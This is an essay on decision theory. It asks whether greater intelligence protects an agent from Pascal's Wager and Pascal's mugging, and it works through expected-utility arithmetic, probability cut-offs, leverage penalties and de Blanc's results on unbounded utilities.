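# Whether intelligence protects an agent from manipulative payoffs, and why its decision rule is a separate matter

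## The claim, and the parts of an agent that it separates

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. An agent here is anything that chooses among options based on what it believes and wants, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. On the standard theory, the agent weights how good each possible outcome would be by how likely it is. This works well for buying insurance, but it has a known weakness. A large enough promised reward can outweigh almost any doubt that the reward will arrive, so someone who can offer only promises may be able to steer the agent.

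Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, gave this weak spot a particular reading in May 2015. In a post titled "No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work" he argued that researchers could usefully start on the safety of artificial intelligence long before the technology matured, and he offered some sample problems. One of them, under the heading "Weird Decision Theory", was Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. Alexander held that the problem has nothing to do with intelligence. His passage runs together four claims that are worth pulling apart:

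- Accurate estimates do not protect against the Wager. A very intelligent person could put the right probability on God's existence and the right badness on Hell, and still find the bet compelling.
- Intelligence supplies the very calculation that recommends the bet.
- Most people shrug the Wager off even when they cannot find the flaw in it, and it is not obvious how they manage this.
- Patches that block the Wager without a real understanding of where the mathematics goes wrong mostly open loopholes somewhere else.

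How people resist is an empirical question, and finding out whether a patch leaves some cases uncovered requires examining that patch. The claims about estimates and calculation are easier to check, because anyone can test them on the Wager with a small table and two lines of arithmetic.

### Pascal's Wager

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, left the argument in his *Pensées*, a bundle of notes that he never finished. He was not trying to prove that God exists. He argued that a person who cannot tell either way should still live so as to come to believe, since the believer stakes something finite against a chance of infinite happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* breaks the argument into three premises, beginning with a table of payoffs in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite numbers:

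| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Next comes the premise that a rational person gives God's existence some probability p above zero. The last premise is that a rational person takes the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The calculation is then short:

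Wager for God: ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞

Wager against God: f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p) = a finite number

The first line equals infinity whether p is one half or one in a trillion. Even a lifetime spent studying theology to refine p would not change the recommendation unless p came out at exactly zero. This strongly supports Alexander's claim about estimates.

Intelligence might sometimes help. A strict atheist may argue that the idea of an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being contradicts itself, set p to zero, and so remove the infinite term. This is an exception to Alexander's claim, since intelligence is useful for finding proofs of impossibility. But ordinary evidence against a hypothesis keeps lowering its probability without ever bringing it to zero. A person might also decline to assign p any number because they think the evidence is too thin to support one, and then the calculation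 cannot start. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, treat zero, extremely low and undefined probabilities as distinct cases for this kind of reason.

An intelligent agent can also notice possibilities that Pascal's table leaves out. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason in the same way. If rival gods each reward their own followers without limit, the table needs more columns, and the calculation gives infinity for several incompatible faiths. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking such ties by wagering on the most probable god. Accurate estimates would then matter a good deal for choosing a god, but they would not free anyone from wagering.

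Antony Duff and Alan Hájek found a problem that bears on Alexander's second claim, the one about calculation. Tossing a coin and wagering for God only if it lands heads has the same expected utility as wagering outright, because half of infinity is still infinity. So does going out for a hamburger, as long as there is some chance that the person will end up a believer anyway. The rule therefore ranks every action with such a chance equal first. Some philosophers have defended the argument. Bradley Monton replies that a person who loses the toss is back where they started, with the same reason to toss again until heads comes up, and Hájek himself has built versions of the Wager that avoid the tie. Still, on the bare argument, Alexander concedes slightly too much to Pascal when he says that careful mathematics gives a bad verdict, because it gives no verdict and leaves the intelligent agent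 without guidance.

Enormous finite rewards do not cause this problem in the arithmetic. Half of a trillion is less than a trillion, so tossing a coin for the bet is worse than taking it, and the recommendation is definite. A swindler would also name finite stakes. In "Pascal's mugging", Nick Bostrom's stranger promises a vast but finite reward, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's threatens a vast but finite number of deaths. Such stakes make a cleaner test of Alexander's point.

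### What intelligence improves

Pascal's three premises line up with three parts of an agent. One is its credences: a credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Another is its utility function, a numerical scale of how good each outcome is for the agent. The remaining part is its decision rule, the procedure that turns credences and utilities into a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides the standard theory in the same way, into a probability function, a utility function and a norm for combining the two. For an option *a* that may lead to any of the outcomes x₁ to xₙ, the norm uses this quantity:

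EU(*a*) = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

Here p₁ is the agent's credence that *a* will lead to x₁, u(x₁) is the utility of x₁, and so on. An expected-utility maximizer picks the option with the largest sum. Other rules treat these inputs differently. Maximin, for example, compares options only by their worst outcomes, without using credences.

A working agent needs computing power as well, to list its options and trace where each of them leads.

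Alexander's claim is worth testing if intelligence means the ability to form accurate credences and to compute the consequences of options. More intelligence then improves two of the agent's four parts, its credences and its computations, more or less by definition. The credences become more epistemically accurate, meaning closer to the truth or to what the evidence supports. (These standards can differ. A credence of one half that a fair coin will land heads fits the evidence perfectly but is never close to the truth, whichever way the coin lands.) The computations reach further and contain fewer errors. More intelligence need not improve the agent's utilities. A clever agent may find out that a prize is less pleasant than advertised, but this doesn't settle how much the agent should care about pleasantness. The decision rule receives better inputs but is not itself improved. Philosophers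 commonly study the rule on its own. For example, the normative theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* is a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a reason to doubt that enough computing power could settle an agent's decision rule. Soares and Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a precise definition of a process that identifies the best available choice in any decision problem. They concede that no machine could run such a process, but argue that someone who cannot state what the best decision is, even in theory, is probably not ready to build shortcuts that look for it in practice. The obvious candidate is to calculate the expected utility of each available action and choose the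 action with the highest. This requires defining what would happen if the agent took each action, but a deterministic program in a deterministic world will take only one. A faster processor cannot work out what would have followed from another action until somebody has defined the question, and in 2015 Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory definition. Their *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* accordingly lists world-models, decision theory and the specification of values as separate problems.

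Someone might reject this division by defining intelligence as skill at getting what one wants. A rule that gives wallets away to strangers would then count as a lack of intelligence, and Alexander's claim would be false, but only because this definition includes the decision rule. Whether knowledge and calculation are enough to protect an agent would still be an open question.

A more troublesome objection concerns the utilities. Constructivists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, hold that preferences define an agent's utility function. The theorist looks at what the agent would choose among gambles and finds the numbers whose expectation those choices maximize. If utility is only that, it seems odd to say that two agents have the same utilities but follow different rules, because the numbers were worked out by assuming one particular rule. Separating utilities from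 the decision rule is most natural for those who think utility measures something real, such as strength of desire, for which there can be evidence besides choices. Constructivists can accept a version of the separation too, but showing how takes an example.

### Two agents and one bet

Two agents have identical credences and utilities. Someone offers each of them a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion units of utility in exchange for 1 unit.

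One of them maximizes expected utility. A one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion units is worth 1,000 units in expectation, so the agent expects to gain 999 after giving up 1 unit, and it accepts. The other agent does the same calculation but treats any chance below one in a million as zero, so it counts the offer as a loss of 1 unit and refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea of rounding tiny probabilities down to zero to Nicolaus Bernoulli, Buffon and d'Alembert in the eighteenth century, and counts Monton among its present-day defenders. An agent with such a rule can also reject Pascal's wager if its credence in God is small enough.

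No fact about the world divides the two. Each knows that the buyer will almost certainly end up 1 unit poorer, and each can recite the other's calculation. Better information could bring them to the same choice, but only if it moved the chance a long way:

| Chance of the trillion | Value to the maximizer | Value to the agent with the cut-off | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,999,999 | 9,999,999 | Both pay |
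| 1 in a billion | 999 | −1 | Only the maximizer pays |
| 1 in 10 trillion | −0.9 | −1 | Both refuse |

The maximizer breaks even at a credence of one in a trillion. Between that and one in a million, a range of six orders of magnitude, the agents choose differently whatever the evidence shows, and a seller who can name any prize can widen the range. If the maximizer's credence drops to one in a quadrillion (a 1 with fifteen zeros), a prize of a quintillion units (eighteen zeros) brings its expected gain back to 999. This assumes that the buyer's utilities have no ceiling and that its credence does not fall as fast as the prize grows. Both assumptions are open to challenge, but if they hold, accuracy about the odds protects the maximizer only until the seller offers a large enough prize.

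A faster computer would not help either agent, since the sum has two terms.

The maximizer would come out ahead in the long run, but this supports its choice only if it receives enough offers. Over a billion independent offers, it has about a 63 percent chance of winning at least once, and one win pays for all the tickets a thousand times over. Over a million offers, its chance of winning at all is about a tenth of one percent. An agent that meets the seller once, or even every day of its life, receives too few offers for the long-run argument to apply.

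The example is also a reply to the constructivist. The agent with the cut-off prefers a trillion units to nothing, yet if the ticket were free it would be indifferent between a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion and nothing. This violates independence, one of the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944 for preferences that maximize expected utility. Independence requires that an agent that prefers one thing to another also prefer any chance of the first to an equal chance of the second. So no choice of utilities can make this agent an expected-utility maximizer, and its preferences alone show that it follows a different rule. A single refusal to buy the ticket would not show this, because a maximizer that valued the prize at less than a billion units would refuse too.

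### Whose loss it is

By the maximizer's own standard, paying was the better option, even though it will hand over a unit and get nothing back 999,999,999 times in a billion. Getting nothing is bad luck, as it is for a householder who pays for fire insurance in a year without a fire. Even if the seller is a fraud who knows that there is no prize, the buyer may have followed its evidence and its rule without error. The fraud's profit shows that the rule is open to exploitation, but not that the agent has failed by a standard it accepts. Exploitation here means another party's predictable gain, at the agent's expense, from the agent's following its own rule.

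Other losses are harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a small fee to swap what it holds for something it likes better. It starts with A, pays to swap it for C, pays to swap C for B, then pays to swap B for A. It now has what it started with, minus three fees, which it ranks below what it started with. Decision theorists call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off. This is a loss by the agent's own lights, meaning that the agent itself ranks the result below one it could have had. Arguments that a decision rule is *irrational*, rather than just odd or disadvantageous, usually need a certain loss of this kind.

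Any scheme that works on an agent through its decision rule therefore raises three questions, besides whose loss it is: whether better credences would help, whether more computation would help, and which change of rule would stop the scheme and with what drawbacks. For the seller's ticket, better credences help only if they put the chance below one in a trillion, and more computation does not help. A cut-off that ignores chances below one in a million stops the sale, but it also makes the agent turn down a bet worth 999 units by the standard calculation, along with every other long shot below the cut-off, including the honest ones. Cut-offs also have other defects.

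## Pascal's mugging: a wallet lost to correct arithmetic

The seller of the trillion-unit ticket named one prize, but a more persistent swindler would keep raising it until the buyer agreed. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) puts such a swindler in a dark alley with a fictional Blaise Pascal. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he can only make offers. In exchange for Pascal's wallet, he promises to come back the next day with double its contents, then with ten times its contents, and Pascal refuses both times. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his word. Pascal says one in a thousand, so the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that his estimate applied to a debt of 100 livres. He thinks a payment of 20,000 livres is much less likely because he doubts that the man has that much money, and so far these estimates protect him from the mugger's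 offers.

The mugger then stops offering money. He gets Pascal to agree that Pascal maximizes expected utility, measures utility in happy days, values 2,000 such days twice as much as 1,000, and puts no upper limit on utility. The mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the probability that these powers are real at one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he might make that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion.

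The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, or 1 unit of utility. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the trade exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

Hand over the wallet: 1,000 quadrillion × (1 / 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99

Keep the wallet: 0

Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics. He also says that the critics of his Wager have made him doubt whether infinite values make sense. The mugger replies that his powers are strictly finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

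A more accurate estimate would have protected Pascal no better than it protects the buyer of the ticket, and a faster computer would not have helped him either. If years of studying confidence tricksters had led him to put the chance a thousand times lower, the mugger could have promised a thousand times as many days and brought the surplus back to 99. Pascal could also allow for mistakes in his own estimates, as his friend advises in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022). But on the plain calculation, the mugger can offset any credence above zero by promising more, and Pascal has already granted that the story is possible.

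By his own standard, Pascal made a good trade. But the mugger can return with the same offer until Pascal has nothing left. The essayist Gwern calls this a money pump in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, though strictly it isn't one, because no number of repetitions makes the loss certain. It is still severe exploitation. By Pascal's own estimate, if he gave up his wallet every day for eighty years, his chance of ever receiving a payment would be about three in a trillion.

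### Asking for the odds before naming the prize

Peter Baumann, a philosopher who replied to Bostrom in the same issue of *Analysis*, thought the order of the questions explained the trick. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) begins with a game in which you name a number, your opponent names a number, and the higher number wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. In the next game, you name *n*, your opponent names *m*, and your opponent wins if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. This looks more mathematical but is the same game. Pascal goes first in this game when he says "one in 10 quadrillion" before he knows what the mugger will promise.

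Baumann also points out that Pascal had earlier lowered his credence when the mugger promised more, and that the mugger did not object. If Pascal may lower it again after hearing of 1,000 quadrillion days, his old figure no longer applies to the offer. Intelligence would then help protect him, because a good reasoner matches his credence to the claim.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that Pascal's doubts should be about whether the magic exists, whatever the size of the promise. A man who can pay 100 livres may well be unable to pay 20,000, because his money runs out, but magic that can produce any finite amount of happiness could fulfil a large promise as well as a small one. A commenter replied that if the mugger promised only an easy card trick, the chance that he would deliver might be about 0.8, and nobody would stick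 to a one-in-10³⁰ estimate made before hearing the promise. That seems right about card tricks, but the mugger would do the trick without magic. The example therefore shows only that small promises can come true in ordinary ways, and it gives no reason to think that the magical way becomes less likely as the promise grows.

Such a reason would have to come from the promise itself. A bigger number might be evidence that the speaker is a fraud, because frauds like to exaggerate. But this evidence offsets the bigger payoff only if, each time the promise grows tenfold, a genuine magician becomes ten times less likely, relative to a fraud, to have made it. It is hard to see what anyone could know about magicians that would support that ratio for promises of every size.

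Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue and let Pascal try harder. This time he refuses to give a single figure in advance. He offers a formula for his credence that the mugger would deliver *x* days of bliss:

1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

On this formula, no promise is ever worth as much as a millionth of a day, so the mugger can't succeed by raising *x*. He therefore leaves *x* open, and Pascal has to guess it. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will promise *x* days at 1/2ˣ, which makes the whole deal worth a few billionths of a day. Then the mugger brings in his Boss, who says that for any promise of *x* days, 2ˣ colleagues will silently promise the same. The 2ˣ cancels the 1/2ˣ, so the terms of the sum now rise towards one millionth instead of shrinking to zero. Since there are infinitely many terms, the sum is infinite.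 Pascal doubts the story about the colleagues and divides everything by 1,000 quadrillion, but the result is still infinite.

Pascal can repair this as well, by putting 2ˣ into the denominator of his own formula. The mugger then asks why he did not choose that formula in the first place, and Pascal has to admit that he chose it only to keep his wallet. He can always find credences under which he should refuse a particular offer, but he also needs evidence, or some prior reason, for holding them.

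### Payoffs that grow faster than probabilities shrink

Pascal makes up his probabilities on the spot. An agent that had a principled method for assigning them before it met a mugger might do better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality and coined the phrase "Pascal's mugging", aimed his version at such an agent. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) assumes the agent uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The method treats each hypothesis about the world as a computer program. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is *K* bits long, the hypothesis starts with a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, called its prior, which the agent then adjusts in the light of evidence. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million.

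A stranger now tells the agent to hand over five dollars, or he will use magic powers from outside the simulated world in which they both live to create and kill 3^^^^3 people. (Since this is a threat, an agent might also wonder whether paying encourages more of them, but that is a matter of strategy.) The arrows are a notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each new arrow repeats the previous operation:

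- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes
- 3^^^^3 = 3^^^(3^^^3), which repeats the tower-building step about 3^^^3 times

The number 3^^^3 has far more digits than the known universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰), but a very short program can compute it. Adding another arrow lengthens the program by a few bits, which makes the prior somewhat smaller but the number of victims incomparably larger.

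The story about the stranger also needs a long program, which has to specify an outer universe, its laws, and someone in it who cares about five dollars. But this part of the program is the same length for one victim as for 3^^^^3, so it lowers the story's probability by the same factor in both cases. Yudkowsky imagines a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by this fraction still gives, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

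The program-length prior does stop smaller muggings. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered an offer to save 10¹⁰⁰ (a googol) lives. A hypothesis needs about 332 bits to have a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a full description of the stranger and his universe plausibly takes more than that, so the agent can refuse. Yudkowsky thought Bostrom's figures were too small to show the real problem, since he would readily put the chance that a random person runs the universe below one in 10¹⁸. The prior fails at about a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. To make that offer worthless, the hypothesis would have to be more than a googol bits long, and a googol is a hundred billion billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. A googolplex can be written in a few symbols, so the prior doesn't protect the agent from a mugger who knows how to write large numbers briefly.

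Peter de Blanc, then in the mathematics department at Temple University, proved that an agent of this sort is in trouble even if it never meets a mugger. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, makes these assumptions:

- The environment is an unknown function. The agent puts in a whole number and gets a whole number back, and so far it has tried finitely many inputs.
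- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.
- Each of these functions has a probability above zero. There is also a computable floor, meaning a formula that works out, for any program, a positive number below which its probability does not fall.
- The agent's utility depends on the output and is unbounded. Its absolute value is always at least that of some unbounded function that a computer could calculate.

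Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any untried input *k* is undefined, because the sum of *p*(*f*) × *U*(*f*(*k*)) over all hypotheses *f* does not converge to a finite total. The sum always converges when utilities are bounded, so a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc's proof lists all programs in order and defines B(*n*) as the largest output that any of the first *n* programs gives for the input *k*, ignoring those that never finish. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each of these record outputs, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that matches everything the agent has seen and then, on the new input, gives an output whose utility is at least as large as the record in absolute value, so it may be enormously bad. The hypothesis's probability has a computable lower bound, and B infinitely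 often grows faster than that bound shrinks. Infinitely many terms of the sum therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum cannot converge.

The result is that an agent that considers every computable hypothesis gets no recommendation, either to pay or to refuse, much as Pascal's infinite reward gave every action with some chance of salvation the same infinite expected value. A real machine would have to stop after finitely many hypotheses. It would then get an answer, but the answer could depend on where it stopped, and a faster processor would only move the stopping point.

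More evidence does not help either, because the troublesome hypotheses fit the evidence by construction. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and compares policies, which are plans for responding to whatever it may observe. If the agent's utility depends on its perceptions and is computably unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined after any finite history. De Blanc lists four possible changes. The agent could care about something other than its perceptions, though whether its expected utilities would then exist depends on the details. It could also have a utility function that no computer can calculate, consider fewer hypotheses, or have a bounded utility function, which he thinks may be the simplest approach. An agent would not make any of these changes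 just by learning more about the world or calculating for longer.

### Making large claims improbable

Anyone who blames the agent's beliefs will want to attack the computable floor under the probabilities. In a comment that Gwern quotes, on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, the economist Robin Hanson proposed assuming that a random person's claims about what they can bring about have little to do with whether vast numbers of people really get hurt, since few people are ever in a position to decide the fate of very many others. Yudkowsky called the resulting discount a leverage penalty and showed how to calculate it. Suppose that at most 10 people can share sole responsibility for any event, and that at most 10 such decisions can settle any one person's fate. Then a randomly chosen agent has at most a 100 in *X* chance of being solely responsible for the fate of *X* people. As the mugger adds arrows,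 the credence drops as fast as the stakes rise, so the expected value does not grow.

This is better than Pascal's improvised formulas, because the counting argument would make sense to somebody who had never heard of muggers. But it has an odd consequence, which Yudkowsky himself illustrated with a story. The mugger asks for five dollars to save a googolplex people, and the agent refuses, citing a prior of one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky and shows himself at the controls of a computer that runs the world. The agent still refuses, because overcoming such a prior would require about a googol bits of evidence, more than anyone's eyes can take in. It will always be more likely that the agent's neurons rearranged themselves by accident and produced a false experience of the whole scene.

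The problem also arises without a mugger. In a second scenario, a colleague brings the agent some simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. The equations also imply that future people could use dark energy to support a googolplex lives. People now alive could prevent that future by destroying themselves, so the equations imply that their actions could affect a googolplex people. The penalty therefore makes the agent reject the equations, however well they fit the data. Yudkowsky calls such a reasoner a Pascal's Muggle, after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books. The penalty would stop the agent from paying the mugger, but if the equations were true, it would also make the agent permanently wrong about physics.

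The penalty is easier to overcome at smaller scales. Gwern objects that it should lead us to put humanity's chance of affecting global warming at one in hundreds of billions or less, given how many people will live in the coming centuries. That may be the right starting probability, but ordinary evidence can raise it. Yudkowsky considers the much more extreme claim that the hundred billion humans who have lived so far are responsible for 10⁸⁰ future centuries of life. He puts the prior at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room supplies far more. The penalty is insurmountable only for numbers so large that no possible experience could supply enough evidence.

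Yudkowsky also found a partial repair. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. The agent's credence in his promise rises from 1/*X* to a billion over *X*, and multiplying by *X* lives gives a billion lives in expectation. So the agent pays, though it remains almost certain that the mugger is lying. Its decision now depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of *X*, which is sensible. Yudkowsky was still nervous about this reasoning. He wrote that if he saw the sky tear, he would suspect that he had assigned the wrong prior and think again. He granted that this is logically incoherent, but defended it as something a mind with limited computing power has to do.

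A penalty of 1/*X* is not enough to make the sums converge. Saving *X* people with a probability of 1/*X* is worth one life, saving *X* + 1 people with a probability of 1/(*X* + 1) is worth another, and so on forever. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the program-length prior and expected the sums to converge, though he called the question wide open. If he is right, de Blanc's theorem implies that the combination must either leave out some computable hypotheses or let their probabilities fall below every positive computable lower bound.

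For intelligence alone to suffice, the penalty has to be what a good reasoner would believe anyway, for every kind of stake. The counting argument is about large numbers of people, but Bostrom's mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal alone. Yudkowsky has a version that counts points in a network of causes instead of people, which might cover this case. But to describe a world in which his combined prior would be correct, he had to imagine a multiverse where each universe divides a fixed quantity of reality among its parts, and he admitted he was confused about it. Infinite worlds are another difficulty because, as Gwern notes, if there are infinitely many people, everyone could be in a position to affect *X* others, and such positions would no longer be scarce. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post defending penalties of this kind, considers them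 the most promising way to justify keeping the wallet, but concedes that they would not stop an agent from taking some long shots.

Gwern reaches a similar prior through a different argument. He compares three rates at which an agent's credence in a promise might fall as the promised reward rises. If credence falls more slowly than the reward rises, the mugger can keep raising the offer until the agent accepts. If it falls faster, the mugger can split one huge promise into a billion small ones, each believable enough for the agent to accept. The remaining option is for credence to fall in exact proportion to the reward. An agent with this linear prior treats a promise the same whether or not it is split up. The agent may start out too trusting, but it lowers its trust each time a mugger fails to pay, so Gwern argues that its total losses are limited.

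The splitting argument is weaker than it looks, because the small promises are not independent. A mugger who could never raise a billion livres cannot pay one livre a billion times. An agent with accurate credences would consider what the mugger already owes and stop accepting well before the end. Splitting therefore does not rule out a credence that falls faster than the reward rises, and the linear prior is not the only candidate left. Learning from broken promises works only for promises that fall due. Yudkowsky's stranger threatens people in a simulation that the agent will never see, so waiting would never reveal whether he had been bluffing.

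A more basic problem with Gwern's case is that he compares the priors by how much their owners would lose. An agent could adopt a prior for that reason, but it would then be choosing its beliefs to limit its losses, which is closer to changing its decision rule than to improving its estimates. For intelligence to be enough, the linear form has to follow from something about promises and the people who make them. Gwern does offer an argument of this kind. A number that is short to write in our mathematical language is long in some other one, and he suspects that, averaged over all languages, a number's length matches its size. He presents this as an intuition and invites somebody else to prove it.

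### Unnoticed rewards for keeping the wallet

Hiller and Hasan think Bostrom's calculation goes wrong by setting the value of keeping the wallet at exactly zero. In their dialogue, a stranger tells Pascal that if he refuses the mugger, someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss *because* he refused. The mugger protests that this is outlandish. It is, but no more so than his own story, and Pascal overlooked it only because nobody had mentioned it. Hiller and Hasan hold that for each fantastic reward that might follow from paying, an equally probable and equally valuable one might follow from refusing, so Pascal can drop both and decide by the price of the wallet.

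The reply resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager. It leaves expected utility theory unchanged, which makes it the most promising of these replies for anyone who thinks intelligence is enough to protect an agent from manipulation. Pascal needs no cut-off for small chances and no ceiling on his utilities. He only has to list the possibilities on both sides, and a more capable reasoner would be better at this. He also doesn't have to ignore ordinary small risks. Driving a car has a tiny chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two do not cancel. Similarly, stepping away from the mugger lowers the chance of being knocked out.

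The weak point is that the cancellation has to be exact. Commenters under Yudkowsky's 2007 post had already argued that the stranger might just as well kill his victims if he did get the money. Yudkowsky answered that an agent that actually computes the two probabilities has no reason to find them equal, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the slightest difference outweighs everything else in the calculation. The mugger's own words may make the probabilities unequal, because people who make promises or threats carry them out more often than they would by chance. Hiller and Hasan reply that the offer should lower Pascal's credence in the mugger's powers, because someone with unlimited powers is much less likely than a fraud to bother with a wallet.

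They are probably right about the direction of that evidence, but less trust in the powers doesn't by itself make the two sides equal. If paying is even slightly more likely to bring the reward than refusing is, the mugger gets the wallet. If refusing is slightly more likely to bring it, Pascal is safe from this mugger, but the next one need only find a way to make paying the likelier route. Where de Blanc's assumptions hold, neither side has a total, so the totals can't be equal. Pairing the possibilities one by one avoids adding them up, but there are infinitely many, and a different pairing could leave some unmatched.

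Hiller and Hasan accept that some of these possibilities may objectively be likelier than others, but claim that Pascal, from where he stands, has no reason to give either set a greater overall value. Intelligence alone would protect him only if that remained true however much he learned and however finely he calculated. It seems more likely that learning and calculating would give him such a reason. A person who thinks vaguely about remote possibilities can treat them as balanced, whereas Yudkowsky's agent works out a figure for each and acts on the difference. Alexander's suspicion that intelligence supplies the calculation that recommends the bet looks well founded here.

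*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) describes a mugging that involves no magic. In a pub, a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He says the brewery also develops vaccines, and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish the only vaccine against a plague that a secret organization is about to release. Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion, and the rest of the story one in a million if the plague is real, so one in a quadrillion for both. The future could hold ten quadrillion lives, assuming a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that there is a 99 percent chance humanity will die out early anyway, but this still leaves a tenth of a life for the price of a beer. Better information would help more here than it did in the alley. The stake comes from published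 estimates and the mugger cannot raise it at will, so a few facts about the brewery might settle the matter. But the mugger then argues that every action has some minute chance of ending humanity. Driving to one shop might mean colliding with a diplomat on the way to a peace treaty, and driving to the other has its own far-fetched dangers. When Pascal proposes to treat such risks as equal, the mugger answers, as Yudkowsky did, that having a story on each side does not make the stories equally likely. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of these risks do cancel, but an agent that wants to maximize expected utility would have to find out which ones before each trip.

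## An agent that allows for its own mistakes

A maximizer that had to weigh far-fetched dangers before every drive to the shops would often misjudge them, and Pascal can misjudge a stranger in a dark alley just as easily. Russell continues the story after the mugging, when Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the deal he has made, which he considers a wonderful bargain. Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is preying on people who maximize expected utility. He advises Pascal to plan now for the muggers he may meet tomorrow and to allow for errors in his own estimates. This advice doesn't require Pascal to cap his utilities or ignore small chances.

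As long as the muggers behave the same whatever Pascal plans, his best plan is to do what he would have done without one. He expects tomorrow's muggers to vary in appearance, so his credence in their honesty might turn out to be 10⁻¹², 10⁻²⁰ or another tiny number. For each possible appearance, he decides today whether to accept, and he binds himself to the decision. Suppose that, as he sees it today, a mugger with a certain look has a chance *p* of being honest and will promise *u* happy days. Accepting is then worth *p* × *u* − 1, where 1 is the value of his wallet. If Pascal learns from evidence as probability theory requires (by conditionalization), his credence when he meets such a mugger will be exactly *p*, so he will make the same calculation and reach the same decision in the alley.

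This changes if the agent can be wrong about its credences. The offer in the alley looked worth 100 units at Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶, but at 10⁻¹⁹ it would have been worth a tenth of a unit. Few people could tell those two credences apart on the spot.

### Muggers that Pascal cannot tell apart

Arnauld and Pascal start with a simple case. Read correctly, the appearance of half the muggers supports a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in their honesty, and the appearance of the other half supports only 10⁻²⁰. Pascal can't tell the two kinds apart, so he is equally likely to guess high or low whichever kind he meets. The mugger asks for his guess and then promises just enough days that the deal looks worth 1.5 units to Pascal, whose wallet is worth 1.

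Pascal's guess carries no information about the mugger, so the chance of honesty is the same after either guess:

½ × 10⁻¹⁶ + ½ × 10⁻²⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷

| Pascal's guess | Days promised | Value by his guess | Value by his plan | What he should plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.75 | Refuse |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | 7,500 | Accept |

So Pascal should plan to turn down the mugger who seems more honest and hand his wallet to the one who seems less honest, which he finds bizarre. Arnauld explains that a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. The plan also depends on how the mugger decides what to promise. He multiplies the promise by 10,000 to make up for a low estimate from Pascal, although the estimate has no bearing on whether he will deliver. The plan favours suspicious-looking muggers only because they have to promise more. If the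 mugger promised 1.5 × 10²⁰ days to everybody, Pascal should accept after either estimate.

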